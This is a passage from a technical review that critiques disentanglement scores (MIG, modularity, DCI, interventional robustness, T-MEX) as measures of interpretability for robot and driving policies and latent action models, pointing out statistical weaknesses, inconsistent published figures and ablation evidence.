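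The modularity scores are all close together. With 31 to 44 pseudo-factors per network, even a neuron that carried equal calibrated information about two paths would score about 0.97. The LSTM has the highest modularity score, but the rules inferred from its neurons conflicted more than those from any other network. Wang and colleagues measured this by combining the rules from all of a network's neurons and checking for contradictions, such as one rule requiring a variable to be at most 3 and another requiring it to be at least 4. Their conflict measure was 0.45 for the LSTM and 0.11 for the NCP.

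### Disentanglement and the size of the explanation

Wang and colleagues tested whether their scores reflect interpretability by comparing them with the size of the trees' explanations. They used experiments by Lage and colleagues to decide what makes an explanation hard to use. For each network, they counted the paths per neuron, the rules per path and the different state variables per neuron. They treated each variable as a new concept, even a familiar quantity such as speed.

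They then computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. They adjusted the signs so that a positive value always means that better disentanglement went with smaller explanations:

| Task | Score | Paths per neuron | Rules per path | Variables per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Variance | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
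| Pendulum | MIG | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Pendulum | Modularity | −0.11 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah | Variance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| HalfCheetah | MIG | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| HalfCheetah | Modularity | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Driving | Variance | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Driving | MIG | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Driving | Modularity | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

MIG has correlations between 0.42 and 0.77, while modularity never exceeds 0.31. Wang and colleagues conclude that MIG matches explanation quality best.

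The strongest correlations come from the driving task, which has only six networks to rank. If their order were random, the correlation would be at least 0.66 in 63 of the 720 possible orderings (9%) and at least 0.77 in 37 of them (5%). Rules per path and variables per neuron also rank the six networks identically, so the three columns aren't three separate confirmations. In MIG's favour, the pattern holds without the NCP. The correlation is then 0.60 for paths and 0.80 for the other two measures, though with five networks these values are even less certain.

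The published driving results are also inconsistent. The correlations for variance and MIG follow from the scores in the driving table, but those for modularity don't. The paper reports modularity correlations of 0.26, 0.31 and 0.31, while the scores in the table give 0.77, 0.83 and 0.83. Either the modularity scores or their correlations must be wrong. If the scores are right, modularity correlated better with explanation size than MIG did in this task, which reverses the paper's conclusion.

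For the pendulum and HalfCheetah, the correlations probably compare the 30 individual networks for each task, because the six averages for the pendulum would give a correlation of only 0.17 between MIG and paths per neuron, not 0.43. A correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 among 30 networks is better evidence than the same value among six. But the 30 networks aren't independent cases, because the five networks of each design are likely to resemble one another.

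Wang and colleagues suggest that more complex tasks produce better agreement between disentanglement and explanation quality. But for MIG, the correlations are almost the same for the pendulum and the much more complex HalfCheetah, and rise only for driving. The driving task also differs in its training method, use of images and smaller number of networks, so the rise could have other causes.

Even a perfect correlation between the disentanglement scores and the explanation sizes would be limited evidence about interpretability, because both come from the same trees. A tree that divides a neuron's behaviour into fewer paths reduces the explanation size and also changes the list of pseudo-factors. A neuron unrelated to the state can also make an explanation look simpler. One of the NCP's eight driving neurons had a tree with no branches, which counts as one path and no variables. Leaving it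 out raises the average from 4.12 to 4.57 paths per neuron. The correlations can show that networks with a higher MIG tend to have smaller trees, but not that people understand those networks better.

### The ten-person study

Wang and colleagues also ran a study in which ten people predicted what a driving policy would do. Participants saw the camera image and the logic programs inferred from the neurons, then chose between the policy's actual steering angle and a random angle in the opposite direction. They could also answer that they didn't know, and could tick a box to say the logic program wasn't helping. Wang and colleagues count the share of questions without a tick as subjective satisfaction.

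| Policies | Accuracy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.648 | 0.971 |
| The other designs | 0.603 | 0.814 |

They conclude that the logic programs are useful, because accuracy was above 0.5 for both groups, and that people did better with the programs they found more helpful.

The first conclusion doesn't follow, because every participant also saw the road. Someone who sees a bend to the left can guess, without reading any rules, that the car will steer left. The study had no group that saw only the images, so it couldn't measure how much the logic programs helped.

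The gap of 0.045 between the groups of policies is small. The paper describes 62 questions about each group (although it gives the total as 144), so the gap amounts to about three questions per person. Even if all 620 answers in each group were independent, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. The gap may also have a cause unrelated to disentanglement. The ODE-RNN, for example, covered only 42% of its route without crashing, and a policy that drives badly is harder to predict from a picture of the road. The difference in satisfaction is larger, but, as in Colin and colleagues' study, people's confidence may not reflect their understanding.

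The study didn't compare participants' accuracy with the MIG or modularity scores of individual networks. Wang and colleagues call it a "minimal experiment" and ask for more rigorous research with people.

They name two limitations of the method itself. Its rules describe a single moment, so a pseudo-factor can't represent a sequence such as braking and then turning. The trees are also limited to state variables chosen in advance, which may not be enough to describe what the policy has learned. For instance, if a driving policy responded to shadows on the road, a tree based on speed, heading and position would miss that response.

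### Later work

No later study appears to have recalculated these scores on new policies or tested them against human understanding. In *Liquid Neural Networks*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite the paper to support the claim that liquid networks, the family that includes NCPs, are more interpretable than conventional ones. They recommend liquid networks for wireless communication, but their experiments measure prediction error and transmission efficiency, not interpretability.

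*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026), the closest follow-up in its choice of task, compares recurrent networks for lane-keeping. It also uses the VISTA simulator and networks related to NCPs, but measures interpretability differently. One of its measures is the average absolute correlation between each neuron's activity and the policy's steering over a one-kilometre drive. For the paper's preferred design, this was 0.65 in summer scenes and 0.77 in winter.

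This measure rewards almost the opposite of what MIG rewards. If all 19 neurons in one of their networks copied the steering command, the average correlation would be 1, but MIG would be 0 because every neuron would carry the same information. Such a network would be easy to describe, but nobody could tell from its neurons why the car was turning. Both papers report that liquid networks are more interpretable, but Farsang and Grosu's result doesn't confirm that these networks are more disentangled.

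Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) also address the problem of finding factors for a policy. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they define simple concepts before examining the network, such as a range of heights for a landing spacecraft. For each neuron, a search then combines up to five concepts with "and", "or" and "not" to find the formula that best matches when the neuron is active. The match score is the number of states in which the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number in which at least one of these holds.

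In a network that plays blackjack, one neuron matched the formula "the player's total is between 17 and 21" with a score of 0.92. When Jiang and colleagues changed the total from 20 to 14, the neuron became inactive and the network drew another card instead of stopping. Different policies for the same task could share one list of factors because the basic concepts don't depend on the network. This isn't possible with decision paths, but people have to think of the right concepts first.

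*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) addresses the restriction to single moments. It also uses HalfCheetah, and groups states into the same phase if the states are similar and tend to lead to the same next states. The phases repeat in a cycle and sometimes branch. A separate model for each phase shows which state variables influence the robot's actions. These phases could serve as factors that extend over time, but the study derives them from the robot's movements and doesn't examine whether individual neurons encode them.

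## Where the scores mislead about policies

Scoring policies raises problems that don't arise with dSprites, because neurons are scored against decision paths and a robot's own actions determine its data. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which Wang and colleagues changed the trees' settings, deleted neurons and scored a larger network. The rest is calculated from their formulas and published trees, and nobody appears to have measured how large those calculated effects are in trained policies.

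### Factors taken from the neurons themselves

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that circular analysis, or "double dipping", means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. The scores for policies have this problem because the list of factors used to judge each neuron comes partly from that neuron.

Suppose one neuron in a driving policy responds differently to each of four equally common speed bands. Another responds differently to each combination of slow or fast and left or right of the lane centre, and these four combinations are also equally common. A tree with four paths describes either neuron exactly. The formulas for variance, MIG and modularity depend only on how likely the paths are and how well the response identifies them, so both neurons get the same scores if no other neuron is involved. With speed (slow or fast) and side of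 the lane centre as the factors, Ridgeway and Mozer's original modularity score would be 1 for the speed neuron and 0 for the mixed one.

An appendix by Wang and colleagues also shows how sharing the same trees can link the scores to explanation size, although they present it as a test of robustness. They recalculated the pendulum scores with lighter and heavier pruning, which removes branches that improve a tree's predictions only slightly. The networks stayed the same, but MIG rose for all six designs as the pruning became heavier:

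| Network | MIG, light pruning | MIG, default | MIG, heavy pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.03 (probably 0.28) | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GRU | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| LSTM | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| CfC | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| NCP | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

(The paper prints the first FC value as 0.0284, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

They also raised the minimum share of recorded steps that a path must cover, from 1% to 10% and then to 20%. This too tends to produce smaller trees, and MIG rose with each increase for every design except the NCP. A higher MIG can therefore accompany a smaller explanation even when the network has not changed. It is unclear how much this contributes to the published correlations between MIG and explanation size, because those compare different networks under the same settings.

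Wang and colleagues chose this method because robot learning has no ready-made list of factors. The trees are limited to three levels of branching, and by default each path must cover at least a tenth of the recorded steps, so a neuron with little connection to the state will still get a low MIG. Fitting the trees on some drives and calculating the scores on others would guard against chance patterns, but it wouldn't help with the mixed neuron, because its tree would describe it just as well on new drives. Solving that problem requires factors from another source, such as the fixed list of concepts that Jiang and colleagues use.

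### The score of a perfect neuron

The speed neuron with four bands also shows that the modularity score depends strongly on the number of pseudo-factors. Each band is a yes-or-no factor that is true a quarter of the time, so its entropy is ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¾ × log₂(4/3) = 0.811 bits. The neuron's activation always determines the current band, so its mutual information with each factor is the full 0.811 bits.

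Calibration removes only a little of this. Take one band as the neuron's main factor. When the car is in that band, the other three are ruled out and the neuron has nothing to add. The rest of the time, each of the other bands has a probability of one third and an entropy of 0.918 bits. The calibrated information about each of them is therefore ¾ × 0.918 = 0.689 bits. The lower bound that Wang and colleagues use gives the same value here. With these four paths as the only factors, the neuron's modularity score is

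1 − (3 × 0.689²) / (3 × 0.811²) = 0.28

If the other neurons contribute 16 unrelated paths, K rises from 4 to 20 and the score becomes

1 − (3 × 0.689²) / (19 × 0.811²) = 0.89

The neuron is the same in both cases. The first score makes it look badly entangled and the second makes it look almost pure.

The published scores run from 0.91 to 0.99, which sounds close to perfect. For comparison, the previous section's four neurons with five paths each scored only 0.83, although they followed their trees perfectly. The table adds imaginary policies of the same kind for the other two tasks:

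| Task | Imaginary policy | Its modularity score | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 neurons, 5 paths each | 0.83 | 0.91–0.96 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 neurons, 6 paths each | 0.93 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Driving | 8 neurons, 5 paths each | 0.92 | 0.97–0.99 |

The trained networks all score higher than neurons that follow their trees perfectly. This may be partly because real paths aren't equally likely, and partly because noise can raise the score. Suppose the speed neuron indicates the right band only half the time, and each wrong band one time in six. It then carries 0.07 bits about each band. The lower bound subtracts the 0.12 bits that any two bands share, and replaces the negative result with zero. So the calibrated information is zero for all the other bands, and the neuron gets a perfect modularity score of 1, however many factors there are. With exact calibration and four factors,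 it would get 0.08.

MIG doesn't have this fault. If no other neuron carries information about the bands, the reliable neuron has a MIG of 1 and the unreliable one has a MIG of 0.09.

Modularity can misrank networks even on the same task, where the number of factors is roughly similar, because the score also depends on the number of paths per neuron. In the HalfCheetah task, the NCP had about four paths per neuron and the other designs about six. Ten perfect neurons would score 0.945 with four paths each and 0.927 with six. This difference of about 0.02 is as large as the NCP's lead over the lowest-scoring design in that task, so tree size alone could explain the lead.

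A simple fix would be to treat all the paths of one tree as the values of a single factor. The speed neuron would then carry 2 bits of information about its own factor and none about the others, so it would score 1 regardless of how many bands it distinguished.

### Tree settings and the ranking of networks

If the scores described the networks themselves, reasonable changes to the trees shouldn't affect which design comes out best. Wang and colleagues tested this on the pendulum with five combinations of settings. In each row below, one setting differs from the default:

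| Tree setting | NCP's MIG | Best other MIG | NCP's modularity | Best other modularity | NCP's rank in modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.365 | 0.306 (ODE-RNN) | 0.955 | 0.955 (GRU) | 1st |
| Light pruning | 0.340 | 0.289 (ODE-RNN) | 0.944 | 0.956 (GRU) | 4th |
| Heavy pruning | 0.366 | 0.357 (CfC) | 0.959 | 0.960 (GRU) | 2nd |
| Paths cover at least 1% of steps | 0.346 | 0.282 (FC) | 0.965 | 0.970 (GRU) | 2nd |
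| Paths cover at least 20% of steps | 0.343 | 0.380 (FC) | 0.930 | 0.948 (FC) | 4th |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their analysis is reliable. They say that most of the measures consistently rank the same design first, and that modularity is slightly less robust but has a consistent top three.

The table doesn't support the claim about modularity. Only the GRU is among the top three under all five settings, and the NCP is outside the top three under two of them. Under the default settings, the NCP ranks first by 0.0001. In the paper's main results its lead is 0.014, because the mismatch already noted in the GRU's score affects every design except the NCP.

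The claim holds up better for MIG. The NCP ranks first in four of the five settings and second in the other, and the LSTM always ranks last if the fully connected network's odd value is a misprint. The other models' ranks are less stable. When the minimum share rises from 10% to 20%, the fully connected network moves from third to first and the ODE-RNN from second to fifth. The rank correlation between the orders at 10% and 20% is only 0.49.

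The test covers only the simplest of the three tasks and doesn't vary the number of bins. Nobody has shown how the settings affect the driving results, where the NCP's MIG was twice that of any other design. A lead that large would be harder to overturn than the NCP's lead on the pendulum.

### Neurons that the car can do without

Wang and colleagues provide a direct test of how much it matters that the scores ignore the policy's output. They removed the eight scored neurons of the NCP driving policy one at a time and measured how much of the route the car then covered without crashing. The table combines their results with the published tree of each neuron:

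| Neuron removed | State variables in its tree | Paths | Performance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heading, heading error | 6 | 0.24 |
| 1 | heading error | 2 | 0.07 |
| 2 | heading, heading error | 4 | 0.09 |
| 3 | speed, sideways deviation | 6 | 1.00 |
| 4 | speed | 4 | 0.97 |
| 5 | speed, sideways deviation, heading error | 5 | 0.29 |
| 6 | speed, sideways deviation, heading, heading error | 5 | 0.03 |
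| 7 | none | 1 | 1.00 |

Neuron 4 is close to what disentanglement is meant to produce. Its tree divides speed into four bands, which makes it easy to label, but the car drives almost as well without it. Neuron 6 involves four state variables, and without it the car covers very little distance. The modularity score weights every neuron equally, so a policy could raise its score by adding neurons that each track one variable but contribute nothing to the driving. Wang and colleagues don't publish scores for individual neurons, so readers can't calculate how purity relates to importance in this network.

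Neuron 7's tree never branches, so its only path always holds and has zero entropy. The MIG formula divides by this entropy, so anyone calculating the score has to leave the path out or make up a rule for it.

The trees themselves were a much better guide than the scores to which neurons mattered. Wang and colleagues read the rules and correctly suspected that neurons 3, 4 and 7 had little influence, since a car can stay in its lane without tracking its speed closely. If they chose these neurons before seeing the results, the probability of picking all three by luck was 1 in 56. The table also shows that the five essential neurons are exactly those whose trees use the heading error. Reducing the rules to a score discards this information.

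Researchers had found a similar gap in image classifiers. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes experiments that found little relationship between how selectively a neuron responds to certain classes of image and how much accuracy drops when it is deleted. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) used mutual information and found that deleting the neurons in one layer with the most information did the most damage, but in another network the relationship between information and damage was negative.

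*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites a study of language networks in which deleting neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than deleting less selective ones. It also describes an experiment by Leavitt and Morcos, who penalized selectivity during training and found that networks can work well without it. It concludes that the selectivity of single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks.

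Deleting one neuron is also an imperfect test. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that a network may store an important property in several neurons, in which case no single deletion reveals the property's importance. In the driving policy, neurons 3 and 4 both track speed, so either might compensate for the loss of the other. Wang and colleagues plot the car's path with neurons 3 and 7 removed together, but removing 3 and 4 together would be more informative.

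More recent work on large robot models also distinguishes what a network represents from what affects its output. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) altered the instructions given to two such models and measured both how much their internal activity changed and how much that activity affected the output. The two measures diverged for words about direction in one model, GR00T N1.7. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts a feature as part of a mechanism only if intervening on it changes what the robot does.

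The scores could help to decide which neurons to test only if they favoured the important ones, and nothing in their formulas makes them do so. A defender could answer that they were never meant to measure importance, and that they take little computation. That advantage is small in a simulator, where testing eight neurons takes only a few hundred short drives. It is larger for bigger models. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests as resource-intensive, because the robot has to carry out the task again after each change.

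### A layer of 128 neurons

The networks in the main experiments had four to ten neurons to score. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes an earlier system that links a policy's factors to logic rules as "small in scale", apparently referring to the one by Wang and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues did try one larger network, a Decision Transformer, which treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence. They took a trained model that runs well in HalfCheetah and scored the 128 numbers in its last hidden layer that it uses to predict the next action:

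| Network | Variance | MIG | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0.007 | 0.167 | 0.981 |
| Six small networks (range) | 0.011–0.026 | 0.145–0.216 | 0.960–0.979 |

The larger network has better variance and modularity than any of the small ones, and its MIG is slightly below their average. But its rules are much harder to use. One path requires the vertical speed of the robot's front tip to be at most −1.959 and the angle of its back shin to be at most −0.256. A single path like this is easy to follow, but 128 neurons produce a very large number of them. Wang and colleagues write that this "drastically increases the cognitive load" on readers.

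The high modularity score is partly due to the large number of paths. The paper doesn't report how many there were, but with five per neuron there would be 640. A neuron that carried equal calibrated information about 13 of these paths and none about the others would still score 0.981. In the small networks, which had about 40 to 60 paths, the same neuron would score between 0.69 and 0.80.

To shorten the explanations, Wang and colleagues suggest fitting trees to principal components, the weighted combinations of neurons that vary the most. Ten components account for 82% of the variance in the layer, so ten trees could replace 128. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the new factors would contain similar information to the old ones. There are two reasons to doubt that they would. The remaining 18% of the variance could include signals that matter for rare but important actions. Each component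 also combines many neurons, so a neuron could follow its own simple rule and still match none of the new factors.

The paper presents this as a minimal experiment that shows the method's potential. The experiment shows that the scores can be calculated for a larger network. It is also a clear case of modularity improving while the explanation became harder to read.

### States that the policy chooses

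The dSprites images are the same for every model, but a policy partly determines which states it visits. If a driving policy always slows down for bends, speed and road curvature will be correlated in its data. Another policy might have an identical speed neuron but keep a constant speed, and its neuron could get a different score.

The published trees suggest that the driving policies visited different states. The tree for one GRU neuron has three paths for positions more than 0.61 metres to one side of the lane centre. Each path covers at least a tenth of the recorded steps, so the car was there for at least 30% of them. The NCP's trees have no threshold on sideways deviation beyond 0.15 metres. Their lowest speed threshold is 7.41, while the GRU's is 5.26. The difference between the two networks' scores therefore partly reflects how they drove.

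In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) address the same problem during training. They point out that limited data or limited coverage of the possible states can produce spurious correlations between features, and that methods which make features independent can't separate correlated ones. Their method instead minimizes conditional mutual information, and in their experiments the policies performed better when the correlations changed. The calibration term also relies on conditional information, but it can correct only for correlations between paths and can't supply states that the policy never visited.

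This matters most for failures. The driving data consist of 100 drives of up to 100 steps each, or about 10,000 steps, so each path has to cover about 1,000 steps. If the approach to a crash lasts one second, or ten steps, all 100 drives would have to end in a crash for that approach to get its own path. Three of the six policies, including the NCP, covered the whole route without crashing, so their data contain no crashes and their scores can't show whether any neuron would respond to one.

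Even if a rare event had its own path, it would barely affect the modularity score. An event that occurs in 1% of steps has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. If a neuron carries 0.81 bits about an ordinary manoeuvre and also signals this event perfectly, then with 20 factors the event lowers the neuron's score by about 0.0005. MIG divides by entropy, so it would give the event the same weight as any other path.

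Some of these problems have practical remedies. Researchers could start the car in dangerous positions more often and allow paths that cover only 1% of the steps, as Wang and colleagues did in one of their pendulum tests. They could also feed the same recorded images to every network so that all the scores refer to the same states, but the rules would then describe how each network responds to images recorded under a different driver.

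### Time and memory

Successive moments of a drive are very similar, so 10,000 recorded steps contain much less evidence than 10,000 independent pictures. If a neuron's response and the car's speed each have a correlation of 0.95 from one step to the next, 10,000 steps provide only about as much evidence about the correlation between them as 500 independent samples would. That is close to the minimum number of samples that Joshi and colleagues found MIG needs.

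Two slowly changing quantities often appear related in a short recording, even when they aren't. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018) shows how this can mislead neuroscientists looking for brain cells that represent action values, the rewards an animal expects from each available action. Both action values and neural activity change slowly. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose activity drifted at random and was unrelated to the task. A standard test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, although fewer than 10% should have passed by chance. The test also detected 42% of simulated neurons that did represent action values, so it couldn't distinguish the two groups. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a later study, describes the same difficulty.

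The danger is probably smaller for the driving policies. Their neurons respond to camera images that depend on the car's state, so some relationship is bound to be real, and the 100 drives started at random places. But a tree could still link a neuron's slow changes to the wrong variable. Neuroscientists sometimes check for this by pairing the activity from one session with the behaviour from another. For a policy, this would mean recalculating the scores with responses from one drive and states from another. Any mutual information that remained would be spurious. Wang and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

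The restriction to single moments also affects how the scores treat memory, which five of the six designs have. Suppose a neuron stores whether the road was bending left or right one second ago, and the direction is still the same 90% of the time. The neuron carries one bit about the past direction but only 0.53 bits about the present one. A tree based on the current state would therefore make the neuron look unreliable, even though it stores the past direction perfectly.

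If a neuron's stored information is unrelated to the present state, its decision tree has nothing to split on. The NCP's neuron 7 has a tree with no splits, and the car drives well without that neuron, so it may be idle. The GRU and the LSTM each have one such neuron, while the fully connected network, which has no memory, has none. With only one network of each design, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. Removing the GRU and LSTM neurons would show whether those policies need them, but the published deletions cover only the NCP.

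## Learned action codes and tests by intervention

Each coordinate of a recorded robot action can serve as a factor, so researchers can score latent action models, which are meant to infer actions from video, without deriving factors from decision trees. In these models, an encoder compares two successive frames and compresses the change into a short code, called a latent action. A second network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and this code. Training requires only video, so it can use footage of robots and people without recorded actions. Researchers then pretrain a policy to predict the codes and finish its training on a smaller set of recorded actions.

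*GDLAM* introduces a latent action model whose code has four groups of 32 numbers, one meant for the static scene and three for change. Training penalizes groups for pointing in similar directions and for acting on large areas of the image.

The researchers scored the model on 5,000 held-out pairs of frames, using seven action dimensions as factors. They call these scores "label-free" because the model learns without action labels, but calculating the scores does require labels, since measuring a unit's information about an action requires knowing the action. The table's last three columns give the success rates of policies pretrained on each code. SIMPLER and LIBERO are simulated benchmarks for robot arms, and the real robot did eight desktop tasks, such as putting a pen in a holder.

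| Code | Modularity | MIG | DCI | SIMPLER | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDLAM | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 53.1% |
| MVP-LAM | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 57.3% | 92.4% | – |
| DreamDojo | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 55.1% | 91.3% | 48.8% |
| LAPA | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.55 | – | – | 41.9% |
| UniVLA | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 41.1% | 85.8% | 47.5% |
| Moto | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.49 | – | – | 44.4% |

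(DCI here means only its disentanglement score.)

### What counts as a unit

The modularity comparison is unfair because it groups units for GDLAM differently than for the competing codes. For GDLAM, it pools the information matrix within each group and applies the formula to the four pooled rows, but it treats every competing code as a single block. Suppose a competing code had seven units that each copied a different action dimension, with the same amount of information about each dimension. Its modularity score would be 1 if each unit had its own row, but 0 as a single block, because the block is equally informative about every dimension.

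GDLAM's own score of 0.86 doesn't mean that each group encodes one dimension either, because three of the four groups could be thorough mixtures. If three groups each encoded two of the seven dimensions and the fourth encoded one, with equal information about each dimension, the score would be 0.875.

The appendix's formulas for MIG and DCI apply to single coordinates, which is fairer, but the codes differ in width. GDLAM's has 128 coordinates for seven factors, and Joshi and colleagues found that extra units can raise DCI even when every unit mixes factors. In GDLAM's own test of grouping, DCI rose from 0.48 with one group to 0.88 with four, but the code also became four times as wide. Width can't explain the whole increase, because removing the penalty on similar directions reduced DCI to 0.61 without changing the number of coordinates.

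The MIG of 0.68 is hard to reconcile with the paper's nearest-neighbour estimate that the whole code carries only 1.2 bits of information about all seven action dimensions together. With the 20 equally full bins specified in the appendix, each continuous dimension has an entropy of 4.32 bits, so an average gap of 0.68 requires some unit to carry at least 2.7 bits about one dimension. The whole code must carry at least as much information as any one of its units, so at least one of the two figures is far off. The researchers describe the 1.2-bit estimate as a lower bound and rely only on how such estimates rank the models.

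### Does disentanglement explain the better control?

In simulation, the policy pretrained with GDLAM did best on every task, and the four tested codes ranked the same way on success as on the disentanglement scores. The rankings did not match on the real robot, where LAPA had the second-highest disentanglement scores of the four older codes tested, but its policy succeeded least often, and less often than a policy with no latent-action pretraining (43.1%). GDLAM succeeded in 85 of 160 robot trials and DreamDojo in 78 of 160, a difference that could easily be chance.

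GDLAM's code differs in other ways that could help a policy. It contained the most information about the true actions by all three of the paper's estimates, and a linear model predicted the actions from it with the least error. A code that contains more information about the action is a better training target whether or not its parts are separate.

Pretraining policies on codes learned with and without the penalty on similar directions could separate the two explanations. Removing this penalty lowers DCI from 0.88 to 0.61 but barely changes the estimated information (1.24 to 1.21 bits), so any difference in policy performance would probably be due to disentanglement. But the ablation results cover only disentanglement, information and leakage between groups, not task success. They are also inconsistent, since DCI without the penalty that keeps the static group apart from the rest is 0.64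 in the main text and 0.83 in the appendix.

The same gap affects reinforcement learning. Dunion and colleagues' results support training with conditional mutual information, but crediting disentanglement itself would also require evidence that the agents with better disentanglement scores performed best when correlations changed.

Wang and colleagues' published averages allow a rough check of whether the scores correlate with reward, although none of their networks was trained to be disentangled. Across the six designs, the rank correlation between MIG and reward was −0.41 for the pendulum and 0.09 for HalfCheetah. The correlation between modularity and reward was −0.14 for the pendulum and 0.14 for HalfCheetah. Six designs are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results give no sign that a higher score goes with better control.

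### Changing part of a code

Scores calculated from recorded data can't show what would happen if one group in a code changed and the rest stayed the same. *GDLAM* tested this on 500 pairs of clips. It added noise to one group, let the model predict the next frame, and measured how much the prediction changed in each group's region of the image. A group's region is defined by its "gate", a mask that controls where in the image the group acts. The results form a response matrix, with one row for each group measured and one column for each group disturbed.

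| Code | Response in the group's own region | Average response in other regions |
|---|---|---|
| GDLAM | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| MVP-LAM, the best of the others | 0.68 | 0.24 |

This test can reveal a group that carries information but has no effect on the prediction. Such a group could have perfect mutual information with an action dimension, but its own response would be near zero.

The comparison again favours GDLAM, because its gates confine each group's effect to a small region and the test measures the effect through those same gates. Two groups could both encode the gripper's movement and still show almost no leakage if they acted on different parts of the image. The design doesn't entirely guarantee low leakage, because all the groups also feed a shared signal that affects the whole frame. But the other models have no groups or gates, so the researchers cut each code in half and assigned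 each half a fixed half of the image, although nothing in those models' training linked the halves of the code to the halves of the image.

Noise can also produce codes that were absent from the prediction network's training data. To check for this, the researchers replaced a group's values with real ones from another clip. Each replacement value was realistic by itself, although its combination with the other groups might not be. No entry in the matrix changed by more than 0.03. Even a perfect response matrix does not show what each group represents, and the researchers acknowledge that a group need not match any concept people would recognise.

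### Holding one factor fixed

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, consider changes to the factors instead of the code. If a unit encodes only scale, its output should stay the same when the scale is fixed and everything else changes. Their interventional robustness score measures the worst violation of this rule:

IRS(U, F) = 1 − average over *f* of max_g |u(f, g) − u(f)| / max |u − ū|

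Here u(f) is the unit's average output when factor *F* is set to *f*, and u(f, g) is its output when the other factors are also set to *g*. The denominator is the unit's largest departure from its overall average ū when all factors can vary. A unit's final score is its highest score across all factors, and a perfect score is 1.

This score detects the flaw in the earlier code that MIG, modularity and explicitness together missed. One of the code's units outputs 2A + (B XOR C), where A, B and C are coin tosses. When A is fixed, changing B or C can still move the output 0.5 from its average. When nothing is fixed, the largest departure from the average is 1.5, so the unit's score is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67. Correlated factors also distort this score less. A unit that copies size gets a perfect score even if small shapes are usually on the left, because moving a shape without changing its size doesn't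 change the unit's output.

Suter and colleagues scored five VAEs with ten units each. DIP-VAE in the table is another variant that encourages independent units.

| Model | IRS | Modularity score |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The modularity scores are nearly equal, but the robustness scores differ widely. Across the 50 individual units, mutual information and robustness were positively correlated, though some units scored well on the first and poorly on the second. One DIP-VAE unit followed scale almost linearly and ranked in the top third on mutual information, but its robustness was in the bottom 4% because changing the position or rotation at a fixed scale could shift its output considerably. Each of these effects was too noisy to stand out when the unit was compared with one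 factor at a time. Suter and colleagues recommend using both types of measure.

Relying on the worst case can mislead. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for small shapes and 1 for large ones, but adds 10 at one of 1,000 equally likely positions. With size and position as the factors, its modularity score is 0.9999. Its robustness score for size is 0.05, which is a useful warning if that position matters. But its robustness score for position is 0.95, because the single jump is much larger than the change due to size. Labelling the unit by its best score would make it a position unit, although it signals size reliably in 999 out of 1,000 pictures.

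Despite the score's name, Suter and colleagues can estimate it from labelled records without intervening. They assume that no factor causes another, though factors may have common causes. The records must also include the relevant combinations of factors. If a driving policy always slows down for bends, there will be no records of a sharp bend at high speed, and the maximum would omit the case most likely to expose a fault. A simulator could supply that case by placing the car in that state and rendering the image.

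### Testing for dependence given the other factors

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces T-MEX, which uses yes-or-no tests instead of measuring the amount of information. It starts from a table of which factors each part of a code is supposed to measure. For each part and factor, a statistical test checks whether the two are still related once all the other factors are known. T-MEX is the number of cells where the test result differs from the table, so 0 is best.

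T-MEX therefore doesn't count a correlation between factors as mixing. Wang and colleagues' calibration term has the same aim but conditions only on a neuron's main factor. It misses the mixing in the unit 2A + (B XOR C), whose value gives no information about B when only A is known. When C is also known, the value determines B, so T-MEX can detect the mixing.

Yao and colleagues tried the score on simulated data with correlated hidden factors, where one part of the code was meant to measure only the first factor. They compared a fully trained network, a network stopped after 51 training steps, and the fully trained code with small amounts of two other factors added. R², as before, is the share of variance explained:

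| Code | T-MEX | R², factor 1 | R², factor 2 | R², factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
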